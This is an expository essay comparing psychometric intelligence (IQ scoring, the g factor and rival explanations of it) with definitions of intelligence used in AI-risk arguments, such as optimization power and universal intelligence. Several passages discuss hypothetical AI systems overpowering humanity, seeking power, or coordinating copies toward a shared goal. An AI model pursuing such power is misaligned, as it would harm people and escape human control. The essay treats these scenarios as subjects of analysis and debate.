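# IQ, the g factor and optimization power: what "intelligence" means in arguments about AI risk

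## What do IQ tests and the g factor measure?

Arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be catastrophic claim that a system much more intelligent than people could overpower them, and that its intelligence would not guarantee good goals. Research scientists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) write in *The Problem* that they expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the idea that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. A brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. Psychologists in the best-known science of intelligence, however, mostly study scores on mental tests and how people differ in them. We need to know what these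 scores measure before we can tell whether they track the property that worries people about machines.

### How testers make an IQ score

An intelligence test is usually a set of short subtests. The psychologist Warne lists the common kinds in *In the Know*: defining words, choosing the missing piece of a pattern of shapes, repeating a string of digits forwards or backwards, copying symbols from a key under a time limit, building a design out of colored blocks, doing arithmetic, and answering general knowledge questions. How far such items reflect language and schooling is a separate dispute. No test has every kind of item, and some have only one kind.

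The number of right answers means little until someone compares it with other people's. Early testers did this with a quotient. They found the age group whose average performance matched the child's, divided that "mental age" by the child's real age, and multiplied by 100. A five-year-old who performed like a typical six-year-old got 120. The trouble is that the same child at ten, still one year ahead, would get 110, and a forty-year-old who reasoned as well as a twenty-year-old would get 50. Psychologists dropped the quotient and kept the name. They now give the test to a norm group of people the same age and work out the group's average and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. A person's IQ is then

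IQ = 100 + 15z

where z is the number of standard deviations between that person's score and the average. If the norm group averages 40 right answers with a standard deviation of 8, someone with 52 right answers has a z of 1.5 and an IQ of about 122.

An IQ score is only a person's rank relative to other people. Scores roughly follow the normal curve, on which, as Warne notes, 99.73% of people fall between 55 and 145. Half of the rest, about 1 person in 740, score above 145. Someone at 145 does not have 45% more of anything than someone at 100, and the step from 100 to 115 need not be the same amount of ability as the step from 130 to 145. If everybody's reasoning improved by half overnight, the next norm group would still average 100, because testers set the average there. Among eight billion people, the normal curve puts the highest scorer somewhere near 195, so an IQ of 300 would be a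 rank that no one holds.

### One factor from many tests

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Scores on different mental tests all correlate positively across people, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Among the 29 subtests of the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery, the correlations range from 0.046 to 0.728.

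The positive manifold is a fact about people that needs an explanation, not a product of test design. The statistician Cosma Shalizi has argued that test designers build the pattern in by throwing out whatever fails to correlate, but *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, an openly partisan blog essay, contains a good reply. The designers of the Woodcock-Johnson battery regarded a general factor as a statistical artifact and set out to measure nine separate abilities, and their subtests correlated positively anyway. In a Minnesota study of twins raised apart, participants and many of their relatives took 42 tests from three batteries by different designers. All 861 correlations were positive, including those between tests from different batteries, which no designer could have arranged.

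The general factor, or g, is a summary of that pattern, and a small example shows how to get it. Take three tests and rescale each so that its scores have a variance of 1, which makes 3 units of variance in total. Suppose that every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. Now look for the single weighted sum of the three scores that spreads people out the most, under the rule that the squares of the weights add up to 1. The tests are interchangeable here, so the best weights are equal, 1/√3 each. The variance of that sum is

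(3 + 6 × 0.5) / 3 = 2

which is 2 of the 3 units, or 2/3 of the variance. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component. With no correlation between the tests, the same calculation gives (3 + 0)/3 = 1, or 1/3 of the variance, exactly what one test accounts for alone. For any number k of tests that all correlate at r, the share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k.

*Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) reports that g typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in real test batteries. With ten equally correlated tests, that corresponds to correlations of about 0.33 to 0.56 between tests.

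Many psychologists prefer factor analysis, a related method that splits each test score into a part due to a shared factor and a part specific to that test. A test's loading measures how strongly its score depends on the factor, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. In the example, each loading must be about 0.71, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. The shared factor therefore accounts for half the variance, while the principal component accounts for 2/3 because it also includes some of the variance specific to each test.

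The calculation cannot identify a cause, because it produces a general factor whenever all the correlations are positive, whatever made them positive. Borsboom (2006) adds that the analyst computes a principal component from the scores, much like a total, so it makes no sense to treat it as their cause. The method does show that g is not a quirk of one publisher's test. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which extracts a similar factor from the benchmark scores of AI models, cites a finding that g factors from different human test batteries correlate above 0.95.

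### A hierarchy and a definition

Scores on similar tests, such as two verbal tests or two spatial ones, often correlate more strongly than g alone would predict. The most widely used model of these clusters is Cattell-Horn-Carroll, which has three levels. The bottom level contains narrow abilities, such as memory for digits or knowledge of words. The middle level contains broad abilities, including fluid ability (reasoning on unfamiliar problems), crystallized ability (knowledge and skills already acquired), spatial reasoning and processing speed. The top level is g, the only ability in the model that bears on every mental task. Psychologists often call this model a theory of intelligence. Conway and colleagues object that it is an excellent description of which scores go together but does not explain what people's minds do during a test.

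Warne turns to *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994) for a definition in words. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson drafted this statement during the public dispute over Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray's book *The Bell Curve*, and the *Wall Street Journal* printed it with 52 signatures. The journal *Intelligence* reprinted it in 1997. The statement defines intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complicated ideas, and learning quickly, including from experience. The signatories distinguish intelligence from book learning and skill at taking tests. They hold that intelligence tests measure it well but do not measure creativity, character or personality.

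Gottfredson chose whom to invite to sign the statement and sent 131 invitations, with no chance to revise the text. A hundred people answered in time, of whom 52 signed and 48 declined. Only seven declined on the grounds that the statement did not represent the mainstream, and four disputed the concept of general intelligence itself. The definition therefore had broad support among researchers in the field, though a minority rejected its central idea.

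The definition also describes something a person has, while an IQ score describes where a person stands relative to others. To connect the two, psychologists treat intelligence as a construct, a property they infer from test results because nobody can observe it directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) takes a stricter version of this idea from Borsboom, in which a test validly measures an attribute only if differences in the attribute cause the differences in scores. By that standard, it isn't enough to show that IQ scores predict grades or salaries, because researchers also have to show what produces the scores.

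### Three ways to get the same correlations

Spearman proposed that g was mental energy, a general supply that every mental task draws on. Later researchers proposed the speed of information processing, working memory (the capacity to hold and manipulate information for a short time), brain size and neural efficiency. Arthur Jensen, the best-known later defender of g, called it a biologically based variable but did not settle on which one. Van der Maas and colleagues compare the tests, on this view, to mediocre thermometers, whose readings agree because one real quantity, temperature, drives them all. Their main complaint is that a century of research has brought no agreement on what quantity g is. They describe an alternative in which g resembles an economic index, which summarizes how companies are doing but does not cause any of them to prosper.

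We can't tell from the scores alone which of these interpretations is right, as the three tests from the example show. Suppose that performance on each test is the sum of ten independent mental ingredients of equal weight. If five are shared by all three tests and five are unique to each, every pair of tests correlates at 5/10, or 0.5. This case fits Spearman's account, in which all the tests draw on one common factor.

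Tests A and B could instead share five ingredients, A and C a different five, and B and C yet another five. Each test would still use ten ingredients, and every correlation would still be 0.5. The first component would again account for 2/3 of the variance, even though no ingredient enters all three tests. Godfrey Thomson proposed this kind of explanation in 1916, using the term "bonds". Psychologists now call it sampling theory, because each test samples from a large stock of mental processes.

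Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised three objections to it, which van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, set out:

- Some very narrow tests depend heavily on g, although a narrow test ought to sample few processes.
- Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly, while some tests that look unrelated correlate highly.
- Brain damage sometimes knocks out one specific ability, where overlapping processes would suggest a general decline.

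Van der Maas and colleagues (2017) doubt whether the facts behind these objections are robust. A clearer weakness of Thomson's theory is that he never specified what the bonds were.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway developed process overlap theory to try to explain why scores on different tests correlate. They hold that a set of executive attention processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and suppressing a tempting wrong response, enters a great many test items, while verbal or spatial processes enter fewer. A strong verbal process can make up for a weak verbal one but not for a lapse of attention, because a person has to meet each kind of demand separately to solve the item. Their equation multiplies the chances, so someone with a 0.9 chance of meeting an item's verbal demand and a 0.4 chance of meeting its attentional demand solves it 36% of the time. Poor attention therefore lowers scores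 on many kinds of test, and the scores correlate even though no single process enters every item. *What Is IQ?* concludes that IQ is an index that emerges from several abilities and does not reflect a single general one. Conway and colleagues admit that they cannot yet identify the executive processes central to the theory.

A further possibility is that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated as they grow. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues took this idea, mutualism, from ecology. In a healthy lake the water quality and the number and variety of plants and animals may all be good together because each supports the others, with no general lake factor behind them. In the mind, a larger vocabulary helps a child to reason, and better reasoning helps the child to work out new words. Their model gives each ability its own ceiling and lets it grow toward that ceiling with a push from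 the other abilities. Growth stops when each ability equals its own ceiling plus a contribution from the rest. For three abilities that each pass on a fifth of their level:

x₁ = K₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.2x₃

and likewise for x₂ and x₃, where x is the final level and K the ceiling. Let the ceilings vary independently across people, with equal spread. The final levels then correlate at exactly 0.5, and the three-test example comes back once more, this time with no shared ingredient at all.

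Longitudinal data can help distinguish mutualism from g-factor models in a way that a single table of correlations cannot. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017), Kievit and colleagues followed 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who began with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who began with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a g-factor model did. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (2019), Kievit, Hofman and Nation found the same in 227 children aged six to eight. They also used a simulation to check that such data could have favored the rival models if those were true.

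This is decent evidence that mutual support happens, but it covers only two abilities out of dozens and doesn't rule out a common cause as well. Van der Maas and colleagues themselves think that all three mechanisms may be at work. Which explanation is right affects what "more intelligent" means. If Spearman was right, it means having more of one quantity. If Thomson or the mutualists are right, it means being better at many things that happen to go together in humans, and a differently built mind could be good at some of them and very bad at others.

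### A fact about differences

Even if Spearman was right, it would be a mistake to picture g as a component of a person's mind, like memory. Borsboom (2009), in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, quotes Jensen, who wrote that psychologists could in principle study intelligence in one person, as Hermann Ebbinghaus worked out laws of memory from a single subject, but that nobody could have discovered g that way. As the arithmetic above shows, a correlation across people can't be calculated from one person's scores, because they have no variance across people.

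Borsboom makes the point with cars. Observers who compare thousands of cars might find that "sportiness" summarizes many of the differences among them, and sporty cars do differ mechanically from the rest. But unlike the cylinders or the cooling system, sportiness is not a part that a mechanic can find under the hood.

The structure within each person does not have to mirror the structure across people, and a general factor in a population is compatible with nearly any structure in its members. Borsboom describes a simulation by Peter Molenaar and colleagues, who invented a population in which each person's performance varied over time according to a different pattern, some with one factor and some with as many as four. When they analyzed the differences between these people, a single factor fitted well.

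In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) had 101 adults aged 20 to 31 perform nine tasks of memory and mental speed on about 100 different days. They asked whether a person who was having a good day on one task was also having a good day on the others. One of their measures of how evenly the tasks share in a general factor has a maximum of 3. It was 2.93 for differences between people and averaged 2.08 for day-to-day differences within a person. The within-person average fell to 1.06 once the researchers removed the gradual gains from practice. Individuals also differed markedly in their patterns.

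A defender of g can fairly reply that good days and bad days reveal only what changes from day to day, so a stable cause would not show up in them. Borsboom concedes that if a person's ability is constant and only measurement error varies, the daily correlations should be about zero. The experiment rules out using g to describe how one person's performance fluctuates, but it leaves open whether something stable in each person causes the differences between people.

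Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether it makes sense to say that g causes differences in test scores without a mechanism inside each person. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argued that differences in a trait such as g might cause differences in scores even if the trait has no causal role in any individual. Weinberger replied that such a cause must act within persons if it acts at all. *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015) discusses this objection. Weinberger seems right that something in Jane must explain why she can solve an equation that John cannot, but the explanation can differ from pair to pair. Jane may beat John because she holds more steps in mind, and beat Joe because she knows a better method, but both count as the same kind of advantage when measured by g.

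It follows that a mind with nobody to compare it with has no level of g, however well it reasons, plans and learns.

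## What do AI risk arguments mean by intelligence?

People who warn about AI need an idea of intelligence that makes sense far outside the human range and applies to a single system, because a mind with no peers could still design a vaccine or break into a bank. *Universal Intelligence*, by the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), explains why IQ is unsuitable. An IQ score places someone within a group, but one machine might outperform another by many orders of magnitude, and every advance in technology would change the group. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the MIRI researcher behind many of the best-known arguments about AI risk, mocked the use of IQ by asking readers to imagine the Wright brothers building their airplane with the help of a "Fly-Q" test, which measured wingspan and maneuverability against the average pigeon.

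### The size of the target

Yudkowsky's own proposal, optimization power, measures how small a target a process hits in a space of possible outcomes. *Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses a Toyota Corolla as an example. If you shuffled its atoms, you would almost never get a vehicle of any kind, and if you shuffled only the parts of its air conditioner, you would nearly always get a car that can't cool itself. Working Corollas are a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements, and the designers found one of them.

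To calculate it, list every possible outcome and rank them all by the preferences of whatever is doing the optimizing. Then count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one it achieved:

optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved / all possible outcomes)

Optimization power is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the size of the target. A process that exerts 20 bits can hit a target that makes up about one in a million of the possible outcomes. Blind luck has at most a 1 in 2ᵇ chance of reaching b bits or more, so a high figure suggests that something other than luck produced the outcome. Steering is a plain word for bringing about outcomes that rank high by a given goal.

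Suppose a thief opens a lock with a six-digit code. Only one of the lock's 1,000,000 settings opens it, so the thief has exerted −log₂(1/1,000,000), or about 19.9, bits of optimization power.

The same sum works for a mental test. Take a matrix test with 36 items, each with eight options for the missing piece of a pattern. There are 8³⁶ ways to fill in the answer sheet, which is 2¹⁰⁸, and only one of them is perfect. A perfect score is therefore worth 108 bits. For a sheet with one mistake, we have to count the perfect sheet and every sheet with exactly one wrong answer. There are 36 items to get wrong and 7 wrong options for each, which makes 252, so 253 sheets are at least as good:

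108 − log₂ 253 ≈ 108 − 8 = 100 bits

One wrong answer lowers the figure by 8 bits. Someone who answers 18 items correctly, half of the total, gets about 24 bits, less than a quarter of the figure for a perfect score.

Neither the 19.9 nor the 108 is an IQ, because neither calculation compares the person with other people. If adults average 20 right answers on the matrix test with a standard deviation of 6, a perfect sheet gets an IQ of 140. Against a norm group of engineering students who average 28 with a standard deviation of 4, the same sheet gets 130. It scores 108 bits in both cases. The number of bits also depends on features of the test that have nothing to do with the person. With four options per item, a perfect sheet would score 72 bits, and with twice as many items it would score 216. The 19.9 bits for opening the lock don't measure the thief's intelligence either, because a thief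 gets the same score by working out the code from the wear on the buttons as by finding it on a sticky note.

### Efficiency and breadth

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" and never equated it with raw bits of optimization power. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) builds up the definition in three steps. The first is optimization power, which Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, had because it could steer a chessboard toward a win. The second is breadth, which Deep Blue lacked because it could do nothing else. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. The third is efficiency, which distinguishes the engineer from natural selection, since natural selection has breadth too. Evolution has produced butterflies,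 which no engineer could build, but *Optimization* calls it stupid by human standards because it needed billions of years and a planet full of organisms to do so.

He treats this definition as tentative. He writes that someone asking why fire is hot would be safer to start by pointing at the bright hot stuff coming out of the sticks. Defining fire as the release of phlogiston (a substance early chemists wrongly believed in) would build a theory into the question. For some purposes he would rather point at intelligence in the same way, as whatever comes out of brains and lets people play chess, price bonds, invent guns and work out gravity.

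Legg and Hutter tried to pin down breadth with mathematics. They began with definitions by psychologists, such as Anne Anastasi's, on which intelligence is the combination of abilities that a person needs to survive and advance in a particular culture. From these they distilled their own, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

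The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything the agent has seen, done and received so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of what the agent will see next and of how much reward it will get.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
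- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a very short description, and a long random string does not.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π), the total, is the agent's universal intelligence.

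In one simple game, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two fair coins. The prize for a correct guess is 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on, so the total can't exceed 1. An agent that always guesses one head is right half the time, so its V, the total it can expect to win, is 1/2. For an agent that always guesses two heads, V is 1/4. If the shortest program for the game were 10 bits long, the game's weight would be 1/1,024, and the game would add about 0.0002 more to the better guesser's universal intelligence than to the other's. If the program were 30 bits long, the weight would be about one in a billion.

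Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward an agent for trying simple explanations first. They note that intelligence tests already do this. After 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

Deep Blue scores poorly on this measure. It would earn a lot of reward in chess, but chess is one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue would earn little elsewhere. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations would outscore it. Nobody knows how a human would score. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not do very well compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain specializes in handling information from human senses. If they are right, many readers would conclude that the measure is flawed.

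AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Hutter, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment in E, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with what has happened so far, and picks the action with the best expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K in general. The formula does not account for the computing resources an agent uses, so it measures breadth but not efficiency in Yudkowsky's sense. It also does not include an agent's own preferences, because the environment determines the rewards, much as a tester decides which answers are right.

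### Means, ends and predictions

Bostrom uses "intelligence" informally to mean something like instrumental rationality, which he glosses as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This skill doesn't depend on results, so a brilliant planner in a prison cell is still brilliant. Bostrom deliberately leaves out whether the ends make sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be extremely good at planning, including at moving all his pain to Tuesdays. Bostrom wants to predict what different kinds of system would do, and a system can have great influence on the world without being wise.

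In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell writes that we will not find out what intelligence is from IQ tests. He defines something as more intelligent the more likely its actions are to achieve what it wants, "given what it has perceived". Even the gut bacterium *E. coli* has a little intelligence by this definition, since it swims straight for longer when the sugar around it is increasing and changes direction sooner when it is decreasing.

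The words "likely" and "given what it has perceived" in Russell's definition distinguish good decisions from good luck. Legg and Hutter illustrate the difference with a man who lays twenty $10 bills on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the bill, and one who says no loses it. By the thirteenth bill any sensible player says yes, but the man has planned all along to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and live. Yes is still the intelligent answer, by Russell's definition as well, but raw optimization power is higher for the survivor because it depends only on the outcome.

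Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the most recent version in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They define intelligence by the work it does, just as an engine can be defined as anything that turns other kinds of energy into motion. They divide that work into predicting what will happen and steering toward chosen outcomes.

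Predictions can be scored against what happens, but the scoring rule needs some care. Suppose the chance of a blue sky is 80%, and a machine's score is the probability it gave to what happened. If it honestly reports 80%, it averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If it claims to be certain of a blue sky, it averages 0.8, so the rule encourages false confidence. Scoring by the base-2 logarithm of the probability removes this incentive. The honest report then averages about −0.72, and a report of 99% averages about −1.34. Two excellent predictors with the same information will therefore give nearly the same probabilities.

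Skill at steering toward a goal does not determine what the goal is, so two systems that are both excellent at it may have no goals in common. Opposing generals can be equally skilled, and to judge whether Alice has ordered dinner competently, you need to know that she hates pineapple on pizza. Making a system more capable makes its predictions more accurate, but does not by itself give it goals that people would like.

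Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers not to picture "artificial book smarts", and they don't think a machine could safely do only the predicting. Good predictions sometimes require experiments, and experiments require plans. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the magazine *Reason*, objects that being able to run experiments would make a weather model more accurate but wouldn't let it control the weather. This is a fair point about weather models, but it doesn't show that a system good enough at planning experiments would be bad at planning anything else. The review also complains that the definition covers markets, since they both predict and steer. Yudkowsky and Soares probably wouldn't mind, since they use the stock market as an example of something that predicts.

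### Problems with the count

Optimization power is the only one of these definitions that gives a number anyone can work out by hand, but only after someone has decided which outcomes to count. The burglary measured 19.9 bits when we counted the lock's million settings, but it measures 1 bit if we count only two outcomes, "open" and "shut". Neither count is wrong, and outside locks and board games there is often no obvious list of outcomes.

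A second difficulty is that the measure depends on which preferences we attribute to the mind. A mind that wanted the exact sequence produced by 30 coin flips would have exerted 30 bits, so if we could choose the preferences freely, we could attribute any outcome, even the arrangement of a pile of gravel, to a powerful optimizer. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky answers that a description of what the mind wants must save more bits in predicting events than it takes to state. Stating that the mind wanted those 30 results takes 30 bits, so the hypothesis saves nothing. If that sequence and the next thousand all spelled out lines of Shakespeare, the hypothesis that the mind wanted Shakespeare would save many bits. This seems right as a test for the presence of an optimizer, but it needs repeated observations and can mislead when the preferences are unusual. Suppose a conscript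 wants to fail the 36-item matrix test to avoid the army, and gets every answer wrong. A tester who assumes he wants right answers would measure zero bits, although he has exerted about 7 by his own ranking, on which fewer right answers are better.

A rarer outcome is also not always harder to achieve. In a comment on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, a reader named Toby compared two tasks, each with an output of ten million bits. In one, no two neighboring bits may differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization. In the other, the bits must form a pleasant song when played as an audio file. A vast number of strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, even though this task takes a musician and the first takes only a few lines of code.

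Yudkowsky replied that the first task only looks easy because people spot the short program without effort, and that it really is harder for something that guesses at random and learns only whether each guess is right. He proposed treating how impressive a feat is to humans as a separate, more complicated idea. Another comment in the discussion objected that a searcher who learns how good each attempt was, not just whether it passed, would still find the identical bits much easier than the song. That objection seems correct about search, and it means the measure ranks targets by size, not by the skill needed to hit them.

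Later writers have tried to fix the measure. *Mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012) looked for a formal version of Yudkowsky's description, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews several candidates. The simplest fix replaces the count of outcomes with the probability of doing at least this well if the agent had done nothing or taken some default action. If a thief pressing buttons idly would enter 123456 one time in a hundred, opening a lock with that code counts as only 6.6 bits of optimization. But somebody has to supply the default probabilities. As one reader commented, it is easy to get a taco in Berkeley and hard to get one in a desert, and working out probabilities that reflect this is most of the problem.

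Another repair tries to account for how much better one outcome is than another. On the original measure, coming second out of three is worth 0.58 bits, whether the second-best outcome is nearly as good as the best or nearly worthless. The 2023 review considers using utilities, numbers for how much the agent values each outcome, and measuring the share of the expected value above the worst outcome that comes from results at least as good as the one achieved. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 9 and 10. The best one accounts for 10/19 of the value, which is 0.93 bits. Adding a catastrophe with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening reduces that share to 1,010/3,019 and raises the score to 1.58 bits, although nothing that can happen has changed.

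John Wentworth's version turns utilities into probabilities so that each extra unit of expected utility counts as one extra bit. But utilities have no natural unit, so an agent that values money would exert a hundred times as many extra bits if we wrote its utilities in cents instead of dollars. The review ends without endorsing any measure.

### Intelligence or power?

The economist Robin Hanson raised a more basic objection in a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*. He asked what distinguishes intelligence from wealth and power, which also allow people to achieve unlikely goals. A billionaire can open the six-digit lock by hiring a locksmith.

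The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel met the same objection years later. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had defined intelligence as power, and that his definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Requiring a wide range of domains doesn't solve the problem, because a dictator's power extends across many domains. Stalin was not a physicist, but he got an atomic bomb by ordering physicists to build one.

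Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that intelligence is efficient optimization, so we should divide the bits of optimization by the resources used. Stalin had an army, a secret police and the labor of a whole country, and dividing by all that should bring his score down to a plausible level.

Taken literally, the division does not work as a measure of intelligence. A device that opens locks by trying every code in order needs 5.5 tries on average for a one-digit lock and achieves 3.3 bits, or 0.6 bits per try. For a six-digit lock it needs about 500,000 tries and achieves 19.9 bits, or 0.00004 bits per try. By this measure, the same device is 15,000 times less intelligent on the harder lock. Likewise, a chess program that runs on a phone and plays like a beginner could score higher than one that runs on a warehouse full of chips and plays like a grandmaster. Without the division, however, searching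 through everything usually counts as the best method, as a reader of *Optimization* pointed out.

A participant in the discussion *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) argued that no division is needed, because the original measure already accounts for the use of memory and computing time, since a machine that spends too long calculating achieves nothing. This argument covers resource use that hinders the machine itself, but it doesn't address the case of Stalin, who got his results through his resources.

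Hanson thought that dividing optimization power by resources made little sense and suggested using the economist's production function, which describes how output changes with each input. Yudkowsky objected that economists compare unlike inputs by their market prices, which leaves the difficult task of valuing them to whoever sets the prices. He conceded that his own division was "handwaving", but he was prepared to defend a partial ordering, in which one mind is more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources.

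The partial ordering avoids the absurd conclusion. It lets us compare Stalin with rivals such as Trotsky, who also had high office and a following in the early 1920s, and it suggests that Stalin was better at party politics, but it doesn't rank him against Isaac Newton. Even the comparison with Trotsky depends on the date from which we count each man's resources, because Stalin acquired most of his, including the secret police, by steering. We also can't rerun the history to see how much of his success was luck.

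Legg and Hutter's measure handles Stalin's case more neatly, because it would average his results across every environment, from the coin game upward, without his police to help him. Bostrom's definition avoids the problem because it covers only skills, and an army isn't a skill. So the charge that AI researchers have defined intelligence as power is true of raw optimization power, and of Patel's one-line definition if a person's army counts, but not of every definition in use.

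Yudkowsky could also accept the charge and keep his argument. In *Optimization* he says that discussing whether AI could harm humanity on a global scale requires only the idea of a powerful optimization process. A machine that wiped out humanity would do the same harm even if it were "not really intelligent". But if intelligence simply means the ability to get results, it is trivially true that a more intelligent machine gets more of them, and someone still has to show that the machines companies are building are becoming more intelligent in that sense.

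Patel's essay is strongest where it questions the link between skill and power. He accepts that an AI could seek power, but notes that AI systems are becoming smarter through training on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and doubts that this kind of skill correlates strongly with power. Physicists do not run the world, and Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the US government as legitimate and it gives him authority, not because his brain is the best optimizer on Earth. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, although a country with many inventors like him went on to build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

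A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's version of the essay replied that thousands of nearly identical copies of one AI might cooperate toward a shared goal without the authority and trust that humans need to work together. If so, a group of machines could have the advantage Britain had without needing its politics. We could then learn little about such machines from Patel's examples of powerful and powerless people, though the commenter assumes that the copies would share a goal.

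### Compared with an IQ score

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller points out that psychologists use "intelligence" in at least two ways. Cognitive and evolutionary psychologists use it for abilities that all humans share, and IQ researchers use it for differences among humans. The g factor belongs to the second use. Miller thinks Russell's definition is much closer to the first, and that people confuse the two when they imagine a superintelligence as a person with an IQ of 900.

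IQ tests measure differences between people, so they don't capture abilities that nearly every adult has, such as recognizing a friend's face, following a conversation and crossing a cluttered room. If everyone got full marks on a subtest, its scores would have no variance, so they could not correlate with anything and the subtest would contribute nothing to g. A machine without those shared abilities might still be much worse than any adult at getting things done in a house or an office.

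An IQ score is a rank, while optimization power is meant to be an amount, which is why the perfect answer sheet kept its 108 bits when the norm group changed. In practice the contrast is less sharp, because the bits measure the size of an achievement rather than an ability. To compare minds, Yudkowsky instead asks which does better with equal resources. This also ranks them, although it needs only two minds and no norm group.

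Unlike steering, an intelligence test has answers that the tester fixed in advance, and a person who steals the answer key is cheating. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky rejects skill at chess as a measure of intelligence because real life has no rule against taking the opponent's queen off the board, and he wants a definition that respects creative shortcuts. Measured as optimization power, a perfect score obtained with a stolen answer key still counts for the full 108 bits.

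Psychologists also ask people to do their best for an hour or two, because they want to know what someone can do. They treat a test-taker's boredom or lack of cooperation as a source of error. A person's effect on the world depends more on what she does on ordinary days, including whether she finishes what she starts and whether she cares about the goal at all. The AI definitions differ on whether this behavior counts as part of intelligence. Bostrom defines intelligence as a skill, which a brilliant procrastinator has even when she doesn't use it. Optimization power and Legg and Hutter's formula depend on what an agent actually does, so she would score badly on both.

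Finally, an IQ test measures one person without a phone, a colleague or a library. Optimization power applies to anything that steers outcomes with whatever resources it has, including an economy, which can't take an IQ test. A reader of *Optimization* remarked that he might manage to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but would be lucky to build a wooden bicycle on a desert island. Yudkowsky answered that this was why he spoke of optimization processes and not just optimizers, since it takes an economy and a history of science to produce a nuclear power plant.

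## How much of a test score reflects language and schooling?

A skeptic would be partly right to say that intelligence tests mostly measure whether someone speaks the language well and paid attention at school. This matters for machines because a computer system can take in far more language and schoolwork than any person.

### Eleven subtests

The Wechsler scales, probably the best-known intelligence tests, have versions for children and for adults. *On the Nature and Nurture of Intelligence and Specific Cognitive Abilities* (Kan, Wicherts and colleagues, 2013) measured how much each subtest depends on culture by the share of its items that testers changed when they adapted the scale for 13 countries.

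| Subtest | What the person does | Items changed |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Defines words | 35% |
| Information | Answers general knowledge questions | 22% |
| Comprehension | Explains customs and everyday practical situations | 15% |
| Similarities | Says what two things have in common | 9% |
| Arithmetic | Solves word problems in the head | 8% |
| Picture Completion | Spots what is missing from a picture | 3% |
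| Picture Arrangement | Puts pictures in an order that tells a story | 2% |
| Block Design | Copies a pattern with colored blocks | 1% |
| Coding | Copies symbols from a key against the clock | 0% |
| Digit Span | Repeats strings of digits forwards and backwards | 0% |
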